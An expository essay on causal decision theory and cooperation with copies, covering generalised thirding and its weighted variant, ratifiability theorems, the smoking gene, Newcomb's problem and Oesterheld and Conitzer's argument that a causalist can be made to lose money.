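Cooper and colleagues first try to approximate the dependence function F. Each time Theodora wakes, she runs N simulations and uses the share that cooperate in place of p. As N grows, her behaviour gets closer to F. This works for any continuous dependence function, meaning one without sudden jumps.

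With 2N simulations and one real Dorothea, the advantage of cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1). This is positive, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy when N is large. But as N grows, both the advantage and her credence that she is the real Dorothea shrink towards zero. In the limit, she would be certain that she was a simulation whose choice made no difference, so she would have no reason to prefer either act.

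The approximations also have to be sensible, because one can make any policy the limit of ratifiable policies by adding tiny ripples to F. But whichever approximations one uses, some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the set of ex ante optimal policies.

A local model avoids the need for ever more simulations. It only has to be accurate for small changes to the policy that Dorothea expects to follow, which requires F to be differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every point. Suppose that she expects always to choose cooperation. She can then model Theodora as running one simulation at each waking and cooperating with probability 0.949 if it cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea has a credence of 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being a simulation. Choosing cooperation costs 1.6 if she is herself, because her choice takes effect only 80 per cent of the time, and gains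 1.2 if she is a simulation. The expected advantage is

(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 = 4/15

so always cooperating is ratifiable.

The local model is wrong for large changes. If Dorothea always chose defection, the model would give Theodora a 0.527 probability of cooperating at each waking, but the true probability is √0.1, or about 0.316. Cooper and colleagues reply that a causalist doesn't need to know what would happen under a very different policy. She takes as given the policy she expects to follow and considers changing one act. This reply is fair, but it means the simulations she believes in vary with the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues treat that policy as evidence about which simulations exist, not as a cause of them.

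### Weighting positions by how strongly they respond

Generalised generalised thirding (GGT) does without simulations. It uses two quantities for each dependant: a weight ρ, for how strongly the dependant responds to the agent's policy, and a transformation τ, for what the agent's act turns into if she is that dependant. Suppose that the agent shifts her policy by a small step ε towards act a. The dependant's probability of cooperating then changes from F(p) to approximately

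F(p) + ερ(τ(a) − F(p))

where τ(a) is the dependant's probability of cooperating if the agent is that dependant and chooses a. In other words, when the agent's policy moves towards a, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the speed.

GGT multiplies the expected number of times each position occurs by the weight of whoever is there, so the formula for generalised thirding becomes

P(s) = ρ(s)E[#(s)] / Σ ρ(s′)E[#(s′)]

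For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ can leave the act unchanged, in which case GGT gives the same answer as ordinary generalised thirding. A stranger whose F is constant can have a weight of 0, and the agent then gives no credence to being that stranger.

In the odder case of the contrary twin, the weight can again be 1, but τ swaps the two acts. The agent has a credence of 1/2 in being someone who will do the opposite of whatever she decides. She should defect, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if she is herself and by 3 if she is her twin. Defecting is also the best plan, since her twin will then cooperate and she will get 5.

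In the square-root version of the twins' story, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8, the probability that the drug doesn't affect her reasoning, and Theodora a weight of 2 for each of her two wakings. The total weight is 0.8 + 2 × 2 = 4.8, so Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is Dorothea and 5/6 that she is Theodora at one of her wakings.

If she is Theodora, choosing to cooperate makes cooperation at that waking more likely by 0.2/√(0.8p + 0.1). Theodora cooperates at the other waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), so choosing cooperation makes it 0.2 more likely that she cooperates at both. That is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to Dorothea. If the agent is Dorothea, cooperating costs 2. The expected advantage of cooperating is

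(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

This is the same for every p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to choose cooperation.

A weight of 0.8 for Dorothea doesn't quite satisfy the definition of GGT, because it leaves out what she does when she is confused. A weight of 1 satisfies it if choosing cooperation leads her to cooperate with probability 0.9 and choosing defection leads her to cooperate with probability 0.1. Her credences are then 1/5 and 4/5, and she should still cooperate, because cooperating has an expected advantage of (4/5) × 0.6 − (1/5) × 1.6 = 0.16.

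### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The main theorem applies to every problem with differentiable dependence functions. In these problems, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GGT if and only if no slight shift towards any act would raise the ex ante payoff to first order. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same condition for exact copies. Every ex ante optimal policy meets it and is therefore ratifiable, as Piccione and Rubinstein had proved for exact copies.

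The proof shows that the following two quantities are equal:

- the rate at which the ex ante payoff rises as the agent shifts her policy towards an act
- the total weight of all the positions, multiplied by the causal advantage of that act over her present policy

The argument extends the one for exact copies. When the agent shifts her policy slightly, each dependant's policy shifts in the direction given by τ and at a speed given by ρ. She still adds up the effects one position at a time, but she divides by the total weight instead of the expected number of positions. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the sum, so she approves of a shift exactly when it would improve the plan.

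For example, Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p. The total weight multiplied by the advantage equals the coefficient of p, 0.8, whether the weight is 4.8 and the advantage 1/6 or the weight is 5 and the advantage 0.16. Any sufficiently large weights give the same product, because giving a dependant a larger weight makes the agent more confident that she is that dependant but reduces the influence she would have if she were.

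### Whose payoff Dorothea cares about

The theorem assumes that the agent has the same aim at every position. In the square-root example, she thinks she is probably Theodora but still wants Dorothea to do well, even though the story describes each twin as self-interested. If the agent would care about Theodora's payoff when she is Theodora, cooperating lowers that payoff by 2 whenever it changes the outcome. Defecting is then better at every position, whatever credences GGT gives her.

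Self-interested exact copies raise the same difficulty, but it is harder to answer here. Someone who believes in simulations can suppose that a simulated Dorothea would care about the real one. GGT involves no simulations, and it requires Dorothea to believe that she may be her sister while keeping her own interests.

### Predictors who react to any chance at all

Cooper and colleagues prove that if dependence functions can be discontinuous, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can always make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. In their example, a predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if it foresaw any positive probability that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, because under any other policy the wine is certain to be poisoned.

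Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. She then believes the wine is safe. If she is the person with the bottle, drinking gains her 1. If she is somehow the predictor, her choice makes no difference, because the person with the bottle won't drink anyway. As long as she has some credence in being the person with the bottle, she should drink, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

The proof requires a theory of self-locating beliefs to meet two conditions:

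- It is *faithful* if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that has a positive chance of existing. She must also think that, if she is that copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it.
- It is *fanciful* if she gives some credence to being in a position that has no chance of occurring.

No theory that is faithful and not fanciful can make abstaining ratifiable. A fanciful theory could do so by giving the agent a small credence that the wine is poisoned (about 1 per cent of her credence in having the bottle would be enough), but she believes there is no chance that the wine is poisoned if she never drinks. GGT is faithful and not fanciful, though it applies only when the dependence functions are differentiable.

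A predictor with more ordinary powers doesn't cause this failure. Suppose it runs one simulation and poisons the wine if the simulation drinks. If the agent drinks with probability p, her expected payoff is p(1 − p) − 100p², which is highest when p is 1/202. A causalist with a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation finds this policy ratifiable, because drinking has an expected gain of 1/2 if she is the person with the bottle and an expected loss of 1/2 if she is the simulation. To cause the failure, a predictor has to distinguish someone who never drinks from someone who almost never does, and no finite number of simulations could do that reliably.

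### Why beliefs may not depend on the payoffs

Cooper and colleagues also require that the agent's self-locating beliefs not depend on her utilities. Otherwise one could look at the payoffs and then choose whatever beliefs led to the desired act.

They use this requirement to prove a second negative result. Suppose the dependant rounds the agent's probability down to the nearest tenth, so that F(0.37) is 0.3. The dependant chooses twice, and the agent gets 0 if the dependant never picks a certain act, 1 if it picks the act once, and u if it picks the act both times. Every policy that leaves both acts possible is optimal for some range of values of u.

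Consider a theory that makes the optimal policy ratifiable for every u in that range. The two acts must then be equally good for the agent throughout the range, while her beliefs stay the same. Let q be her credence that the dependant picks the act on the other occasion. The advantage of picking it on this occasion is

(the effect of her choice on what the dependant does) × (1 − 2q + qu)

The second factor can be zero for at most one value of u, so the first must be zero. She has to believe her choice has no effect on what the dependant does. Every policy that mixes the two acts is then ratifiable, and the theory gives her no way to choose between them. The same argument applies if the dependant rounds to the nearest hundredth or millionth and so is almost indistinguishable from an exact copy.

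### Copies who share their coin tosses

GGT also assumes that the dependants randomise independently once their policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show why this assumption is necessary with a game in which the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her once and puts $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, it puts the $3 in a random box.

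If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains $0.50 on average and is ratifiable. If their coins always land the same way, any box the agent takes will be empty, so her best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she also expects the simulation to have taken neither. Each box then has an even chance of containing the $3. Taking one has an expected gain of $0.50 if she is real and makes no difference if she is the simulation, so she takes one.

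The assumption matters for exact copies, because two people with the same internal state and the same inputs would get the same result from any coin they tossed in their heads. With the usual payoffs, this doesn't change what the copies should do, because copies who care only about the original should each cooperate whatever the other does.

It does matter if a lone defector gets 10 instead of 5, since copies who randomise separately then do best by cooperating with probability 0.6. When their acts always match, cooperating with probability p gives the original an expected payoff of 2 + p, so always cooperating is best and gives her 3. But that policy isn't ratifiable, because an agent who expects the other copy to cooperate would raise the original's expected payoff by 2 if she defected. The only ratifiable policy is still to cooperate with probability 0.6, which gives the original 2.6 when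 the acts match, compared with 3.8 when the copies randomise separately.

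## Whether the arguments are principled or made to fit

Philosophers often revise a theory because of a hard case, and causalists may do the same. A revision is ad hoc if the only reason to accept its new premise is that it gives the wanted answer in that case. Four questions help to decide whether this is true of an argument for cooperating with a copy:

- Does its main premise have any support apart from the verdict about copies or predictors?
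- Does it still permit smoking when a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, as causalists want?
- Does its verdict survive changes that seem irrelevant, such as the colour of the players' shoes, the method of prediction or the time of the decision?
- Does the resulting theory differ from EDT, and from simply following the plan that looks best in advance?

An argument that fails one of these may still be correct, but its defender has something to explain.

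### Support from outside the disputed cases

Spohn's claim that a decision can have effects besides the act has the most independent support. The toxin puzzle and the reading of faces both support it without involving a copy. His further claim, that a person may already be decided about a problem she has never considered, rests mainly on introspection. He expects readers to notice that reflection often uncovers a decision they had already made. This may well happen to someone wondering whether to accept a job, but when the puzzle is unfamiliar, it is hard to tell whether she has discovered a decision or quickly made one.

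Generalised thirding also has support that is unrelated to making copies cooperate. Briggs defended it with bets offered to a single sleeper, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* treats it as one of two natural sets of beliefs for a player who forgets her own moves. But it makes copies cooperate only if they share an aim, and no argument for thirding shows that they do.

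Price argues from a bet with foreknowledge and Kment from bets on determinism, so a causalist could accept either principle before asking what it implies about copies. Functional decision theory (FDT) is in a weaker position. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, describes Yudkowsky and Soares's work as driven by the intuition that decision theorists have been wrong about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. That intuition may be right, but it is about the verdicts themselves rather than a principle that a causalist could accept before considering them.

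### Beliefs chosen for their consequences

Cooper and colleagues are the most open to the charge of fitting premises to a conclusion, because they write that they are looking for "beliefs that justify good policies". They already know that they want the ex ante optimal policy.

Some of their modelling choices support the charge that the arguments are made to fit. In an appendix, they consider an agent who believes that if she is a dependant, the dependence function transforms her whole policy directly. They reject this idea partly because it would make the ex ante optimal policy unratifiable. They also leave observations such as shoe colour out of their main model, partly because an agent who used such observations might depart from the ex ante optimal policy.

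However, the constraints on utilities, exact copies and impossible positions do rule out some beliefs. If researchers could choose any beliefs they liked, they would not have had to report the failure in the poisoned wine case. Cooper and colleagues even extend that result to theories on which an agent's existence is evidence about what others will do later.

However, the constraints allow the agent any credence strictly between 0 and 1 that she is the copy, depending on the weights chosen, although there is one original and one copy and the evidence plainly favours 1/2. Suppose two exact copies both care about the original and face the usual payoffs. Generalised generalised thirding (GGT) allows each a weight of 1, which gives the agent a credence of 1/2 that she is the copy. It also allows the original a weight of 1 and the copy a weight of 9, which makes her credence 9/10. She must then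 believe that, if she is the copy, choosing to cooperate makes the copy only 1/9 more likely to cooperate. Cooperating has an expected advantage of 1/2 with the first pair of weights and 1/10 with the second.

The best defence is that people often test beliefs by the acts they lead to. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, by Conitzer, describes this as a natural approach to beliefs about one's own position. One builds a decision problem, works out which act follows from each candidate belief, and asks whether that act is reasonable. Arguments from sure losses work like this. But halfing and thirding each give a definite number before anyone looks at the consequences, so the test can count against them. GGT instead starts from how everything in the world varies with the agent's policy, and its weights are whatever reproduces the effect of that variation on her payoff.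 Cooper and colleagues fit their beliefs to the evidentialist's plan, though not to the verdict in each case.

### The smoking gene

In the smoking case, smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of -10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't.

| Argument | May she smoke? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Spohn's decision node | Yes | The gene influences her decision, and her decision does not cause cancer |
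| FDT | Yes | The gene does not compute her decision |
| She may be a copy or simulation | Yes | She cannot be a gene |
| Horgan and Price | Sometimes | Only if the correlation disappears once she knows her desires |
| Kment | Sometimes | It depends on how likely she thinks it is that facts beyond her influence settle her act |
| GGT | Sometimes | Only if the correlation disappears once she knows her desires |

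To apply Kment's theory, suppose the correlation is the same whether or not such facts settle her act, and let k be her credence that they do. Smoking is worse by 5 on the evidential calculation and better by 1 on the causal one, so its expected advantage is (1 − k) − 5k, or 1 − 6k. She should smoke only if k is below 1/6. A causalist who thinks determinism is as likely as not would therefore have to refrain from smoking.

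GGT gives a stranger reason to abstain. If the agent smokes with probability p, the probability that she gets cancer is 0.2 + 0.6p. Cooper and colleagues allow any part of the environment to be a dependant, so the biological state that leads to cancer can be one. It can have a weight of 1, like the agent herself, which gives her a credence of 1/2 in being that state. If she is herself, smoking gains her 1. If she is the state, choosing to smoke raises the probability of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8 and costs her 6. The expected advantage of smoking is

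½ × 1 − ½ × 6 = −2.5

so she should abstain. Seen from the start, her expected payoff is −2 − 5p, and abstaining is also the best plan by that measure.

Defenders of these views can borrow the evidentialist's answer, that an agent who knows her own desires learns nothing more about the gene from smoking. Arif Ahmed gives the example of someone who wakes with all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run are usually late already, but most of them run because they know the time. She doesn't know it, so running would tell her nothing about whether she is late. If an agent's desire to smoke likewise contains all the evidence about the gene, smoking comes out better by 1 in both parts of Kment's calculation. The dependence function becomes flat and the state can have a weight of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Horgan and Price among those who have made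 similar points.

This answer assumes that she can observe whatever the gene does to her. If the gene changed her choices without producing any feeling she could notice, the correlation would remain and she would have to abstain. When the answer does work, it lets an evidentialist smoke too, so the smoking case is no longer a reason to prefer CDT.

The table's "yes" for FDT is less secure than it looks. The gene might alter how its carriers reason, so that carriers and non-carriers compute different functions. An agent who imagines her function returning "smoke" would then have to decide whether to imagine also that it is the carriers' function. FDT permits smoking if she holds fixed whether she has the gene, but its defenders still need a rule that requires this.

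### Changes that seem irrelevant

An agent who cooperates because she doesn't know which copy she is loses that reason once the copies can tell themselves apart, for example by the colour of their shoes. Similarly, the simulation argument gives no reason to one-box if the predictor uses genes or library loans instead of a simulation. FDT also depends on how the prediction is made, since the predictor's process has to involve the agent's decision function in some form. Spohn's verdict depends on whether the agent decides before or after the prediction.

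Planning ahead also makes an agent's choice depend on timing. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider a version of CDT on which the agent follows whatever policy she would have committed to before her first decision. She decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Before the scan she would have committed to one-boxing, so she takes one box. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

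A causalist can fairly say that some of these details matter. An argument that rests on what a decision causes should depend on when the decision happens and how the predictor works, just as locking a door can help prevent a burglary only if it is done beforehand. This defence works for Spohn's argument and the simulation argument, but not for the peppermint, which affects neither the scan nor the money. It helps little with the shoes unless one already accepts that uncertainty about identity was the reason to cooperate.

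The requirement that the method of prediction make no difference also conflicts with the requirement that smoking remain permissible. If a predictor fills the box according to whether the agent has a gene for one-boxing, the case has the same causal structure as the smoking case. An argument for one-boxing against every reliable predictor must apply to this gene as it does to a simulation, and its defenders then need a further reason to ignore the gene for smoking. GGT gives the same advice whatever the mechanism, so it can handle predictions based on shoes or genes, but it also requires the agent to consider whether she is her own disease.

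Such changes can matter for evidentialists too. Carlsmith imagines a light that tells the agent her copy has already chosen. The copy didn't see the light, and some people who saw it would defect, since nothing they do can matter any more. Whether the agent should cooperate then depends on how closely the choices of people who see the light still match those of people who don't. An evidentialist treats this as a question about evidence, and can treat the shoes the same way.

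### Whether anything causal remains

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes an efficacious act, which brings about something good, from an auspicious one, which is only a sign of it, and classes cooperating with a psychological twin as merely auspicious. An argument that stays within CDT should make cooperating efficacious. Spohn's argument does this because the early decision causes both acts. Cooperating is also efficacious for a simulation, or for a copy who wants the original to do well. Each of these theories also differs from EDT in some cases, such as those where players first hear of the game after the copying, or can see their shoes.

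Kment agrees that cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. He could still call himself a causal decision theorist, as could Horgan, because both ask what would happen if the agent did each thing. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* reviews the theories of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce. It finds that all of them except Skyrms's are explicitly concerned with what would happen, and that Skyrms accepts a reformulation in those terms. On this view, a theory can ask what would happen and still be causal. But Horgan and Kment let the prediction vary with the act, while Stalnaker held it fixed.

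Price is content for his theory to agree with EDT, and cooperating is efficacious under FDT only if determining a function's output counts as bringing something about. GGT keeps CDT's formula, but the agent's cooperation is efficacious only on the supposition that she is somebody or something else. GGT also differs very little from ex ante optimisation. Every optimal plan is ratifiable under it, and although it permits other policies, such as Dorothea's policy of cooperating 36 per cent of the time, none of them is a better plan. A reader may wonder why the agent shouldn't just follow the optimal plan without adopting the beliefs. Cooper and colleagues want a justification that she can use at the moment of choice. That is reasonable, but a causalist can use such a justification only if she could sincerely hold the beliefs.

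### Defecting without apology

Many causalists reject all these repairs and defect. Critics usually taunt them by pointing out that in Newcomb's problem one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and asking why causalists aren't rich if they are so rational. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. The predictor, he said, had reserved the riches for irrational people. James Joyce developed the reply in 1999, arguing that a causalist, unlike a one-boxer, makes the best of the situation she is in.

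The same reply applies to copies. With the usual payoffs, an agent whose copy cooperates chooses between 3 and 5, and an agent whose copy defects chooses between 0 and 2. Cooperators get 3, the lower amount in the better pair, while defectors get 2, the higher amount in the worse pair. Comparing these payoffs therefore means comparing agents who had different options.

Carlsmith objects that nobody in the copy case rewards irrationality, since there is no predictor, only another player with the same mind. A causalist can answer that her defense of defecting never depended on anyone rewarding irrationality. Two strangers who both defect also do worse than two who both cooperate, and game theorists don't usually conclude that defecting was a mistake.

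Evidentialists can end up poorer too. In a case by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an oracle truthfully tells the agent whether she will win it. The Red Sox bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose, so EDT seems to favour it every time. Always betting on the Red Sox loses an average of 0.7 per game, while always betting on the Yankees gains 0.7. Carlsmith thinks the case is defective, because the oracle's message and the agent's own choice together reveal which team will win, and the agent's reasoning never reaches a stable conclusion. Anyone who argues from average winnings must still explain which comparisons are fair.

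Recent defenders of CDT seem to write more about predictors and determinism than about exact copies. Schwarz, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, says that taking both boxes is rational even though almost everyone who does it leaves with $1,000. Under Neal's and Fusco's arguments, defecting also remains rational in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

### Rejecting causal decision theory

Carlsmith thinks defecting on an exact copy is crazy and that CDT is therefore wrong. In his version of the case, two deterministic programs in separate simulations can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. He points out that whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, and no trick it tries will make the boards differ. He concludes that each controls what the other does, in every sense that matters for choosing, without causing it.

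A causalist may reply that two televisions showing the same film also match, and neither controls the other. Carlsmith answers by appealing to free will. The past and the program's code already determine what the program will do, so if it is still free, it is free to choose something that the past and its code determine. The same past and code also determine what the copy does. Someone who thinks determined agents can't choose freely will not be persuaded, but many causalists think such agents can.

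He also objects to the values CDT assigns. Suppose a causalist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her copy sends the million. CDT values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. But if she sends, she should expect a million, so she is ranking her options by amounts she would not expect to receive. The causalist can reply that the $10,000 measures how good sending is, averaged over things she can't affect, and is not a forecast. That reply is consistent, but it means that the "expected utility" of an option is not what she should expect to get if she chooses it.

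Ahmed reaches the same verdict on CDT from his example of a bet on yesterday's state of the universe, which involves no copies or predictors. He concludes in favour of EDT.

Carlsmith is less sure what should replace CDT. He finds EDT attractive but thinks it goes wrong when a reliable predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if the recipient either has termites, which would cost $1 million, or will pay, but not both. An evidentialist who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence against termites. But paying doesn't remove termites, and being willing to pay brings more letters. So the copy case could refute CDT without showing that EDT is correct.

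### Taking money from a causalist

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a different reason to abandon CDT, which is that it can lead an agent to buy something that loses money on average. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

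At least one box must contain money, since the seller predicted that the buyer would take at most one. He must therefore think at least one box has a 50 per cent or greater chance of being full. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him, which is at least $0.50 more than its price. But whichever box he buys is full only a quarter of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average, whereas he would lose nothing by not buying. Even if the seller's predictions are right only 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills, and he will still buy and lose about five cents on average.

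They turn this into a sure loss by adding a day. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers not to show him the boxes on Tuesday if he pays $0.20. He foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. This is harder for a causalist to excuse than ending up poor in Newcomb's problem. She can't complain that the seller gave the buyer only bad options, because he could have refused both offers for free.

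The 2021 paper doesn't consider a buyer who suspects that he is a simulation. It only mentions that one could in principle predict a deterministic agent by emulating an atom-by-atom copy. In Cooper and colleagues' version, where the seller simulates the buyer once, the suspicion doesn't help if the buyer and the simulation can't randomise independently. Whatever the buyer expects the other to do, he wants to buy a box if he is real and has no reason to decline if he is the simulation.

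It can help when the randomising is independent. In another variant, the seller runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four do the same thing. The best policy is to buy a box about 5 per cent of the time and favour one of the two, which gains roughly one cent. This policy is ratifiable for a causalist who thinks he may be one of the simulations and cares about the real buyer's money.

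Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but one of the remedies they discuss doesn't change what CDT recommends against a copy. A buyer could refuse to settle on a single probability for each box, and judge each option by the least favourable probability he takes seriously. Each box might well be empty, so he declines both and stops losing money to the seller. Under the same rule, a causalist still defects against her copy in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating could bring as little as 0 and defecting brings at least 2.
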